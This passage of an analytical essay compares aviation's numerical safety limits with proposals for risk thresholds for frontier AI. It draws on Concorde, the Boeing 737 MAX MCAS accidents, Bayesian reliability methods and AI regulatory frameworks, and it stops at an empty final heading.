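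He credits the record to two habits. The first is that manufacturers change designs slowly. Computerised flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. A regulator approving a "new" airliner therefore relies mostly on how its predecessors performed. The second is learning from accidents. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because cracks had started at the corners of their square windows, a weakness that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. The habits depend on each other, because a lesson from one aircraft helps the next only if the two are alike.

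Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which differed from earlier designs in its wings, materials, speed and altitude. One of its roughly 50,000 flights ended in a fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. That is a rate of 20 fatal crashes per million flights, more than thirty times the rate for large Western-built jets in the 1990s. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety and should have refused to approve it.

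One accident cannot support so firm a conclusion. By the statistical method in EUROCONTROL's draft guide, Concorde's true accident rate could plausibly have been as low as one per million flights. If its flights averaged three and a half hours, that low figure, converted to a rate per flight hour, is close to the average for other jets. At that average flight length, the fleet would have flown about 175,000 hours in all, far too few to test the 10^-7 cap on system failures that Concorde's certification introduced.

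The stability of airliner designs is also open to dispute. Downer acknowledges that Slayton and Spinardi's study of the move to composites found that many aviation engineers considered it a radical innovation. If it was, tests and analysis may deserve more of the credit for its success. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of learning from accidents, because a lesson from an accident often takes effect through the analysis, as when the FAA required a third lock on thrust reversers after the Lauda Air crash.

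In a 2024 article, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital but says they stop being useful well short of the reliability that airliners need. This more modest claim is convincing. He was writing after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, apparently because someone had failed to install its bolts. Calculations based on a design do not cover an aircraft that differs from it. He also doubts that regulators can enforce the habits he describes, because they cannot define exactly what counts as a light modification.

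### What billions of hours in service can confirm

Downer agrees that service records have largely confirmed the regulators' assessments. The test arithmetic shows which of the numbers they can confirm.

The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 30 million hours in ten years. If system failures cause no catastrophe in that time, a regulator can be 95% confident that their combined rate is below 10^-7 per hour, which was Concorde's entire allowance for systems. To show with the same confidence that a single failure condition occurs less than once in 10^9 hours, the regulator would need 3 billion hours without an occurrence. That is 40 times what such a fleet flies in 25 years, or about 38 years of flying by all the world's large jets at the 2025 level. Every aircraft would also need to have the same system.

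So experience can verify the total but not the hundred equal parts. This is a limited problem, because passengers are exposed to the total. If every condition exceeds its limit, the excess will probably show in the total, and if only one does, investigators may find it after the first accident or near-accident. But the first passengers fly before this evidence exists, and a type that sells badly, as Concorde did, may never fly enough to produce it.

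### Conservative Bayesian methods

Littlewood and Strigini later helped develop a partial answer to their own objection. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example 99% confidence that a program contains no dangerous errors. The assessor then considers every complete set of beliefs that fits this partial statement, updates each with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

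Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the method to explain how software certification could work. They write the chance that a program survives n flights without failing as

**p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n**

where p is the probability that the program has no dangerous errors, and q is the chance that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but p stays the same however long the fleet flies.

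This makes the required belief much less extreme. Over the example fleet's lifetime of 75 million flight hours, a condition at exactly 10^-9 per hour has about a 7% chance of occurring. A regulator who is 93% confident that a program has no dangerous errors can promise the same 93% chance that the fleet will never have the failure, without estimating a failure rate. But if the program does have an error, it could cause many crashes rather than one, so the regulator also needs evidence from actual flying.

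The table applies the formula to the next period of flying. The middle column uses Littlewood and Strigini's result for an observer without prior information, and the last column gives the worst case for an assessor who was initially 99% confident that the program was free of dangerous errors.

| Next period, compared with the failure-free past | Chance of a failure, no prior information | Chance of a failure, worst case with 99% confidence |
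|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 9% | 0.04% |
| Equally long | 50% | 0.25% |
| Ten times as long | 91% | 0.7% |
| A thousand times as long | 99.9% | 1% |

Flight tests before certification might provide 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues argue that a regulator at first needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes the same kind of staged expansion for self-driving vehicles.

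The fourth step of the critics' argument still holds under this method, because at approval the regulator does not know that the aircraft type will meet its limit throughout its service life. The regulator does know enough to allow the next stage, provided it is willing to stop if something goes wrong.

Everything then depends on the 99%. To estimate it, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 approved programs they would expect ever to fail, or counting the approved programs that never have. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for judging a developer by its record, an observer who started with no opinion would need to see 98 successes in a row to reach 99%. Aviation may have such a record. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, no commercial aircraft crash on record resulted from a failure of software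 developed and certified under DO-178. That claim presumably doesn't cover crashes in which the software correctly carried out a dangerous requirement.

The calculation also assumes that flights are independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, if the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can fall as successful runs accumulate. This is probably because a long series of successes could also occur if failures came in clusters and the first cluster had not yet arrived.

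### Machine learning in aircraft

Conventional certification relies on engineers tracing a program to written requirements. A neural network that finds the runway in camera images has learned its behaviour from examples, and no engineer can say which requirement a given parameter fulfils. This undermines the main source of confidence that a program has no dangerous errors. Calling such a network free of errors also makes little sense, because it will misread some images.

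On the other hand, a network's errors may be frequent enough to count. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in one image out of 1,000. If errors in successive images were independent, it would miss the obstacle in three images in a row only once in a billion. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses the obstacle in the first will probably miss it in the others too. This is the same problem as when three programs fail on the same hard input.

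Certification work has started with the less dangerous uses. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers its Levels 1 and 2, in which machine learning assists people or works alongside them, and leaves out more autonomous systems. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) covers only functions whose failure would have minor effects. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of ensuring that the software on the aircraft behaves the same way as the trained model.

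In the newest statistical work, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. If the log records only that four decisions were wrong, an assessor cannot tell how many were dangerous failures to intervene. They show that even attempts to use such data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with better logs, a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that it needed to brake, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The method does not account for mistakes in those simulations.

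Evidence also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor begins 80% confident that a vehicle is safe enough. After the vehicle completes 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure, the assessor's confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%. The failure probabilities in the example are 10^-3 and 10^-4, far higher than one in a billion.

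## What the budgets leave out: human error, safety nets and misjudged severity

The Concorde derivation gave aircraft systems a tenth of the severe accident rate and did not divide the other nine tenths, 9 × 10^-7 per flight hour, among pilots, controllers, mechanics, weather and everything else. The certification limits therefore add up to the systems' allowance at best, and only if engineers have put every failure condition in the right severity class. ICAO's collision target is broader because it covers en-route collisions from any cause, but anyone calculating the risk still has to decide how to count human mistakes and the warning systems that catch some of them.

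### Crew error as an assumption

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that pilots or mechanics will make a mistake. A fault tree can include a failure rate for a valve, but not for the pilot who must respond when it fails. Instead, the FAA lets engineers assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can recognise the problem and the response would not overload them.

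In the arithmetic, this sets the probability of crew error to zero. Suppose that a malfunction occurs 10^-5 times per flight hour and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly:

| Chance that the crew responds wrongly or too late | Catastrophes per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Zero (the assumption) | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 |
| 1 in 100 | 10^-7 |
| 1 in 10 | 10^-6 |

To stay within the limit for a catastrophic condition, crews would have to respond correctly to this malfunction 9,999 times in 10,000. If they failed once in 100, it alone would use up the whole Concorde allowance for systems.

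The FAA has good reasons for not using a number for human error. *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems* (Brooker, 2002) reviews decades of attempts to estimate human error rates, many of them for nuclear plants. Analysts had too little data on rare events, so they filled the gaps with expert judgement. They also could not be sure that people behave in a simulator as they do at work. Brooker quotes the researcher Moray, who called it "simply fantasy" to think that a single number describes the probability of human error.

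Moray also explained why flight crews survive so many of their own mistakes. An airliner usually gives them time to notice an error and recover, whereas the operators at Chernobyl had none once the reactor became unstable. The chance that a crew fails therefore depends partly on the aircraft's design, so engineers cannot treat it as a fixed property of pilots.

### Accurate flying on the wrong path

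Brooker distinguishes two ways that aircraft can lose separation. An aircraft may be on the right flight path but in the wrong place because its navigation equipment or altimeter is inaccurate. Or it may be flying a route or height that it should never have been given, which Brooker calls "right place on wrong flight path". The traditional collision models dealt mainly with inaccurate equipment.

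Brooker looked at British reports of near misses in 2000 and found none caused by inaccurate radar or the normal operation of altimeters. Most came from failures of procedure or communication, such as a pilot misunderstanding an instruction, a controller forgetting something, or an aircraft climbing or descending past its assigned level. He concludes that a comparatively large part of the collision budget should go to these mistakes.

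Better equipment does little to prevent these mistakes. If a controller assigns an aircraft to a level that is already occupied, the aircraft will fly at that level even if its altimeter is accurate. Analysts of the North Atlantic routes had met a similar problem more than 20 years earlier, when they had to extend a model of navigation error to include mistakes in entering waypoints.

The Asia-Pacific results for 2025 partly support him. Operational risk was higher than technical risk in six of the nine areas, and in the Pacific it was almost 90 times as high. Technical risk was higher in the other three, but one of them was Southeast Asia, where crews and controllers seem to report few of their errors.

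However, near misses are an imperfect guide to collisions. People report what they notice, and neither pilots nor controllers can see that an altimeter is wrong, so near-miss reports will include few altimeter errors even if such errors are dangerous. Brooker's broader point probably still holds, because the monitoring agencies measure altimeters directly and still find that technical risk is small in most areas.

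He also expects the balance to depend on how much of the work people do. The near misses he considered came from a system in which equipment informed controllers and pilots but never made decisions. If equipment resolved conflicts by itself, its failures would take up more of the budget.

### The dispute over safety nets

Two kinds of warning, known as safety nets, can still prevent a collision after someone has made a mistake. A conflict alert on the ground warns the controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. If this does not resolve the situation, collision-avoidance equipment on board tells the pilots to climb or descend.

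EUROCONTROL's policy was that air navigation service providers had to meet the safety target without taking credit for conflict alerts. Brooker replied that the target covers the whole system, alerts included. The choice can decide whether an airspace passes. Suppose that mistakes would cause 6 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour without any alerts, and that alerts prevent nine in ten of them:

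- Without credit, the risk is 6 × 10^-8, four times ICAO's en-route target of 1.5 × 10^-8.
- With credit, it is 0.6 × 10^-8, well within the target.

The case for EUROCONTROL's policy is that a safety net should be an extra margin. If providers could count it, the airspace in this example could have two and a half times as many mistakes and still pass, so the alerts would allow worse control. A ground alert is also not fully independent of the service it protects. It uses radar data that the controller also relies on, and it works only if that same controller responds. Multiplying the two failure probabilities could therefore greatly understate the risk. Leaving the alert out is a simple way to keep the estimate conservative.

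Brooker's first reason is that the target counts mid-air collisions "for any reason". A collision that an alert prevents is not an accident, so it should not count against the target. He also warns that analysts who ignore important barriers and make other cautious assumptions tend to produce estimates too pessimistic to be useful. The service is also hard to separate from the safety net. In his 2006 description of how controllers work, Brooker lists the alert, along with help from colleagues, among the ordinary ways they discover a conflict.

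The way planners derive targets also supports Brooker's view. A target based on past accidents already includes the benefit of whatever alerts were in use at the time, so comparing it with a calculation that leaves out those alerts is inconsistent. The inconsistency matters more for EUROCONTROL's draft targets, which are based on accidents from 1990 to 2002, than for ICAO's target, which is based on accidents from 1965 to 1973.

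Brooker is right about what belongs in the total. But EUROCONTROL's concern justifies a second limit, on how often controllers let a situation reach the last safety net. Brooker's 2006 article suggests how to measure this. Authorities would count all significant breaches of the minimum separation and, separately, those that ground control failed to resolve. If a centre had 500 breaches in a year and failed to resolve ten, its controllers, helped by their alerts, resolved 98%. Fewer breaches would show that people were making fewer mistakes, and a higher percentage would show that they were catching a larger share of them.

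### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Both involved a software function that Boeing had assessed under the FAA's severity ladder.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing already meets the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds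 later.

The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS did not compare them, so one false reading was enough to activate it. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher. MCAS pushed the nose of the Lion Air aircraft down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew reversed each push until the last few, which they reversed only partly.

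#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. It made the same assumptions, which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, for all its models.

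An international team led by a former NTSB chairman, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), traced the assumption about timing. According to the JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), FAA guidance told test pilots to wait before correcting a malfunction, often one second to represent recognition and three to represent reaction. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

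4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty. The first push on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, or about 2.7 degrees at the same rate.

The JATR found no studies to support the four seconds. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so they could use the usual figure without justifying it.

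Boeing also tested the malfunction in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and watched the nose drop. The tests did not include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, or the alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the real flights, the false angle reading that activated MCAS also set off these warnings.

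Three crews are known to have faced the malfunction, the two that crashed and the one that flew the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight. That earlier crew switched off the electric trim after several MCAS activations, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also seem to have switched it off, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The electric trim was apparently on again shortly before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

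The three crews responded in different ways, and none responded as assumed. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

#### What the lower class changed

The malfunction's severity class determined how rare it had to be. A major condition is allowed to occur up to about 10^-5 times per flight hour, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. If the MAX fleet had flown a million hours by March 2019 (a round number), three activations would give a rate of 3 × 10^-6 per flight hour. That is within the limit for a major condition but 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The malfunction was put in the wrong class, though it may well have been as rare as that class required.

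The severity class also determined which design rules applied. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so the rules allow one faulty sensor to cause a major condition. If Boeing had classed the activation as catastrophic, it would have had to make MCAS compare the sensors or add some other safeguard, however rarely a sensor failed.

Finally, the class affected how much analysis Boeing had to do. Under the FAA's current guidance, a manufacturer can often use the service history of similar equipment, or a qualitative review, to show that a major condition is rare enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed safety analysis, usually with numbers. Boeing worked under the 1988 circular, but according to the NTSB, the class also determined the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training under that circular.

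The assumption about pilots thus both let Boeing leave crew error out of the probability and put the condition in a class with a much looser limit. A wrong assumption about a valve's failure rate would have affected only the probability.

Boeing did put one MCAS malfunction in the more severe "hazardous" class, with a limit of 10^-7, for flight outside the normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. But the JATR found that Boeing took credit for how rarely an aircraft flies there, using a probability of 10^-3 from the FAA's flight-test guide. This left a permitted malfunction rate of

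10^-7 ÷ 10^-3 = 10^-4 per flight hour.

If both limits applied to the same malfunction, the requirement on the system was therefore looser for the more severe class than for the major one. The JATR thought that the 10^-3 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to perform, and that using it to meet a safety limit was not standard practice.

#### How the mistake survived

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds. Pilots who tried the new version in a simulator saw no reason to change its severity class. The JATR found no safety analysis of the software after this extension, because Boeing considered high speeds the critical case. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would return the aircraft to normal trim each time.

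A separate analysis of the angle-of-attack sensors considered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. That case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a single false reading, a lesser fault, much more dangerous.

The certification process made this easy to miss. A manufacturer certifying a new version of an existing aircraft has to examine what it has changed and whatever the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. The danger was that the old sensors could affect the new software. The JATR therefore wanted manufacturers to also examine the parts that can affect a change.

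The FAA was poorly placed to notice. It had delegated much of the certification work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people and had an office of 45 to oversee them. Information about MCAS was scattered across several documents, and the FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the system's safety documents but later handed it to Boeing. The JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

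### What regulators changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a malfunction, to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require aircraft to have them.

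Two of the recommendations the JATR made a month later bear directly on the budget. It recommended that the FAA base the crew response times it assumes on scientific studies. It also recommended that the FAA check whether a major condition could be catastrophic whenever keeping it from getting worse depends mainly on the crew.

The FAA (2022) review of the redesigned MAX lists safety issues including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. These are all design features, so correcting them makes the aircraft less dependent on the pilots responding quickly.

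Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The FAA says the act instructed it to emphasise that manufacturers must clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA's 2024 circular implements this. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should now verify that warnings will appear in all relevant situations, that pilots will recognise them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA also says that crew action should not replace appropriate system design.

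These steps would probably have exposed the weakness in Boeing's simulator tests. A manufacturer now has to do more work to justify its assumption about the crew's response. Once it has done so, however, the analysis can still treat that response as successful and set the probability of error to zero, so the budget still leaves out human error.

### Recent accidents and the systems' share

Flying has become so much safer since Concorde that the systems' allowance of 10^-7 per flight hour is now far more than a tenth of the accident rate. The JATR gives a five-year worldwide average, as of 2019, of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. If flights last 1.8 hours, as in EUROCONTROL's data, that is about 2 × 10^-7 per flight hour. Systems could therefore cause half of all fatal crashes without exceeding their allowance. An allowance set at a tenth of the current rate would be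 2 × 10^-8 per flight hour.

By 2025 the allowance permitted more than twice as many fatal accidents as large jets had from all causes. The systems budget also did not cover some of that year's worst accidents. In January a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In November an engine and its mounting broke away from a UPS cargo aircraft as it took off from Louisville. The FAA has separate rules for the strength of an aircraft's main structure, so the probability limits for systems do not apply to a mounting that cracks.

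The worldwide total is a poor guide to the safety of one aircraft type, as the 737 MAX shows. At the 2014 level of flying, the allowance for systems was 5.7 accidents a year. The two MAX crashes, less than five months apart, would not have exceeded it, even though both involved the same function on a model the FAA had certified only two years earlier.

It is also unclear whether these crashes belong in the systems' share. A sensor gave a false reading, the software did what its designers had specified, and the crews did not respond as Boeing expected. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents and singled out incorrect responses to malfunctions. The certification analysis leaves out such accidents because analysts assume the crew will cope, and no other limit covers them.

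Suppose that, out of 100 accidents, a system failure alone causes 10, and a malfunction followed by the crew's wrong response causes another 15. The systems' share is 10% if investigators attribute those 15 to the crew, and 25% if they attribute them to the aircraft. With the larger share, the apportionment formula would make the limit for every catastrophic condition two and a half times as loose, although the accidents would be the same.

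## Proposals for numerical limits on catastrophic AI risk

Whatever aviation's limits leave out, each of them states how often a particular harm may happen. The limits that AI developers have adopted mostly concern what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an early systematic treatment of the subject, distinguish three kinds of limit for the most capable general-purpose systems:

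| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of a harm | A model may not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | A model that can explain how to acquire a biological weapon needs extra safeguards |
| Compute threshold | The computation used in training | The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |

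Harm requires more than a dangerous AI capability. Whether instructions for a biological weapon lead to an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how competent they are and how well society is prepared. A risk threshold accounts for all these factors, but using one requires an estimate of the risk. Testers can measure capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. The amount of computation used in training is even easier to measure, but it is the poorest guide to danger of the three.

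Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. The FAA disregards likelihood only for single failures that would be catastrophic.

### What other industries tolerate

To see how a regulator might choose a risk threshold, Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in other industries, including these:

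| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | One catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 per flight hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10^-6 |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10^-4 per year, acceptable at 10^-6 |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10^-9 per year, acceptable at 10^-11 |
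| Dutch nuclear plants | 10 × N deaths | 10^-5 ÷ N² per year |

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. An AI regulator that did the same would have a wide range to choose from, since the British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000.

The Dutch formula is deliberately stricter for large accidents. The limit is 10^-5 per year for ten deaths and 10^-9 for 1,000 deaths, so the expected deaths it permits per year fall by a factor of 100. If a regulator extended the formula to an AI catastrophe that killed a million people, the limit would be 10^-15 per year, which is too low for any test or service record to show that it had been met.

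The aviation limit of 10^-9 per flight hour is easy to misuse because it is only one failure condition's share of a larger risk budget. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) translates it into one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years of continuous flying. That is correct for one failure condition, but the Concorde derivation assumed a hundred, which together could cause a catastrophe every 1,142 aircraft years. A total limit for AI is better compared with aviation's limit of 10^-7 per flight hour for all system failures, or 10^-6 for accidents from every cause.

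Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. They also describe how the FAA combined its risk limits for US rocket launches in 2016. It had set separate limits of 30 × 10^-6 each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast, and it replaced them with a single limit of 10^-4 for all three together, slightly above the old sum of 9 × 10^-5. A launch can now offset more risk from debris with less from toxic releases, which ICAO's fixed thirds do not allow.

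A regulator could instead weigh harms against benefits. Shipping regulators used revenue to measure benefit, calculated airline revenue per aviation death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

### For and against risk thresholds

The main argument for a risk threshold is that it limits the harm itself. It also puts different dangers on one scale, whereas a company with separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons could accept far more expected harm from one than the other without noticing. A regulator who sets a risk threshold also does not have to prescribe safety measures that may soon be out of date.

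The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Developers also cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face a similar problem whenever they decide who is responsible for a harm, and that a regulator can limit the threshold to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm.

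A threshold also changes what companies have an incentive to do. If the threshold exists before the estimate, a company cannot look at the estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. But the company now has a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different people assess different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. This makes the total harder to manipulate, but small biases can still add up. If five assessors each understate their own step by a fifth, the product is

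0.8^5 ≈ 0.33,

or a third of the correct probability.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely primarily on those when deciding whether to train or release a model. Even in setting capability thresholds, the risk estimate should be one consideration among several. They want regulators to eventually define how much risk is tolerable, because companies impose much of the risk on other people.

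This seems right as long as the estimates are so poor. The FAA also uses its numbers to supplement judgement, but its applicants can at least measure how often a valve fails.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

To convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold, analysts need a model of how the capability leads to harm. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, developed one for cyberattacks. It can be written as

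**yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success**

Analysts first estimate the damage without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each factor, and a simulation combines their estimates and uncertainty.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a capability threshold. Suppose that 20 groups each attempt an attack five times a year. An attack has three steps, with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 10%, and causes $10 million of damage if all three succeed. The expected damage without AI is

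20 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) × $10 million = $20 million a year.

If a regulator allows AI to add $50 million a year, the limit on the total is $70 million. If AI helps only with the third step, the total would reach that limit when the step's chance of success rose from 10% to 35%. The capability threshold would be the benchmark score at which experts expect a 35% chance of success at that step.

But if attacks become easier, more groups may try them. With twice as many attempts, the third step's chance of success could rise only to 17.5%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet account for this connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

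Producing their estimates for one risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five invented cybersecurity experts. Its estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which suggests they are consistent but doesn't show they are accurate. It also rated a model that had mastered one of the benchmarks as much less likely to be useful to real attackers than the human experts did.

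A more serious problem for catastrophic risk is that the method probably underestimates the total if rare, very large events cause much of the damage. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models how often AI catastrophes happen separately from how large they are, and in its simplest case gives the losses an exponential distribution. If the average loss per event is $1 billion, that distribution implies that about one event in 22,000 causes more than $10 billion of damage. Under a power law with the same average, in which doubling the size of a loss cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, one event in 400 does. Analysts with few past events to study could not tell which distribution was right, yet the choice changes the estimated chance of a loss above $10 billion by a factor of 55.

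Other researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries that uses fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, explains that the method needs changing because it assumes analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. They cannot do this for an AI system that performs open-ended tasks.

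A 2025 framework by Wisakanto and colleagues tries to make the search more systematic. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system. They estimate likelihood with the formula

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

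The formula does not assume that its factors are independent, because each depends on the one before. The assessors report likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands fairly represent the uncertainty, but a developer at half its limit and one at twice its limit could fall in the same band.

### What developers' frameworks and the law require

None of these methods gives a tolerable probability. Koessler and colleagues mention a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon, but only as an example of what a company might be accepting when it releases a system. Murray and colleagues would translate a general risk threshold into limits for particular scenarios, but give neither the threshold nor a formula for translating it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise regulators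 and developers to include a margin of safety and to match likelihoods to severities, but leave others to set the likelihoods.

It is not settled whether the test should be a probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) raises the alternative of checking a system against precise criteria in precise scenarios. Aviation does both. It sets probability limits for combinations of failures and prohibits any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

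At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, safeguards or estimates of risk, so they did not have to specify a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, and that the field lacked clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk.

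In Google DeepMind's framework, "Critical Capability Levels" mark the points at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this wording at zero on two criteria for a quantitative risk tolerance because it does not quantify the severity or likelihood of that harm.

EU rules do not set a numerical limit on risk either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define those methods. An earlier draft, quoted by Raman and colleagues, left each developer to describe the conditions under which it would stop because it could not keep risk below an unacceptable level. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations measures training computation, and exceeding it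 brings extra duties, not a prohibition.

California's SB 53 also leaves the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, according to Jackson and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these requirements sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and a regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without first specifying how to calculate that probability.

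These duties also apply to each developer separately, so every developer could comply however large their combined risk. A risk threshold for each company would not necessarily solve this. When AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually limit the increase. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems competitors have already released. If it does, each new model may seem to add little to a risk that earlier models have already raised. If companies also count models they expect competitors to release, each could justify recklessness by assuming the others will be reckless.

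### The perplexity proposal

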